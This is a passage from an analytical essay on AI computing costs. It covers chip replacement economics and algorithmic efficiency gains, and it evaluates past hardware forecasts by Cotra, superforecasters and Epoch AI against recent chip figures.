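Slower progress has a partial offset, because chips would stay worth using for longer. Take an H100 that uses $600 of electricity a year. New chips with the same computing power now cost $26,000, or $5,200 a year over five years, plus their own electricity. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year and efficiency 40%, it becomes cheaper after about six years to buy and run new chips than to keep paying the H100's electricity bill. If both improve only 10% a year, that takes about 24 years, and the H100 will probably break first. (This ignores repairs and the cost of space.)

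Older chips also make up more of the total when purchases stop growing. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, the computing in use equals about 1.65 years of current purchases. If purchases then level off, the computing in use roughly triples to five years' worth, or grows about sixfold to ten years' worth if chips last ten years.

This offset happens only once, and it is weaker where electricity is scarce. An owner with a fixed power supply may replace a working chip early, because a new one that does three times as much computing per watt triples the total from the same supply.

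### Better algorithms

AI companies can also get more from the chips they already have by finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running language models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at models that anyone may run, since competition keeps the margins on those low, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year.

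At that pace, algorithms would improve enough in eleven months to match the entire 2.7-fold hardware gain in the projection's worst case. But it isn't clear that the pace can last for a decade. The data cover less than two years, and researchers find many of these methods by running experiments, so slower growth in computing would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Companies have also used the savings to run larger models for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period.

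### Forecasts that assumed a slowdown

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, forecast when companies would be able to afford enough computing to train an AI that transformed the economy. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes one way Cotra thought a 144-fold improvement could happen in roughly 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chips designed for AI a factor of 6, and cheaper manufacturing, longer use of each chip and economies of scale a factor of 2 each. On a logarithmic scale, transistors supply 22% of the improvement. The forecast implies a 12-fold gain in ten years, which is within the range of the projection above.

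These hardware estimates, which Cotra called the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken" (quoted by Hadshar), were too low. The 2020 forecast was that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on chips in late 2025 bought about 9 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second at peak. If the chips run for three years at a third of peak speed, that comes to 2.8 × 10^18 operations, or half as many if servers, buildings and electricity double the cost. By this estimate, a dollar bought about three to seven times as many operations as forecast.

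Most of the error was in the starting point. In 2022 Cotra raised the forecast for 2025 nearly tenfold, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the reasons. The newest chip in 2020 was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and utilization had risen from a third to about half. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 14. A tenfold error in the present price of computing is equivalent to eight years of progress at Cotra's assumed rate.

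In 2022, a group of 31 or 32 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, made a worse forecast. They expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was already outside their 90% range for 2024.

Cotra's forecast badly underestimated AI progress, but hardware was a small part of the error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra was fairly close on the growth of spending and of computing per dollar. But Cotra ignored the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, when they actually improved about threefold a year.

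In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress. In the model, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030. Designers then fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until that also reaches a limit in about 2033. The model predicts that GPU performance will start to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second with 32-bit numbers.

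The forecast's dates can't be checked yet, but the lower end of its performance range already looks too low. The B200's ordinary arithmetic units reach 0.75 × 10^14 operations per second, so a chip about a third faster would pass it. The forecast leaves out tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI. With 16-bit numbers, the B200's tensor cores reach 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which is above the top of the range, although a 16-bit operation is easier than a 32-bit one.

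The two quantities the model relies on have also become less useful. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the process name to approximate transistor size and set a hard limit at 0.7 nm. imec plans to reach a process named "0.7 nm" in 2033, when the transistor gates will still be 42 nm apart, and to continue to "0.2 nm". The number of transistors per core hasn't fallen towards the limit either. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put the lowest ratio for GPUs used in AI at about 2.4 million, but the B200 has about 11 million per ordinary core because NVIDIA used many of the extra transistors for tensor cores.

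They warned that the model ignored three-dimensional chips and assumed that shrinking would continue at its old pace until it stopped. They give the limit as 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, but that is how many operations one such GPU could perform in three years. They appear not to have divided by the GPU's price. At $30,000 per GPU, the limit would be about 30,000 times lower.
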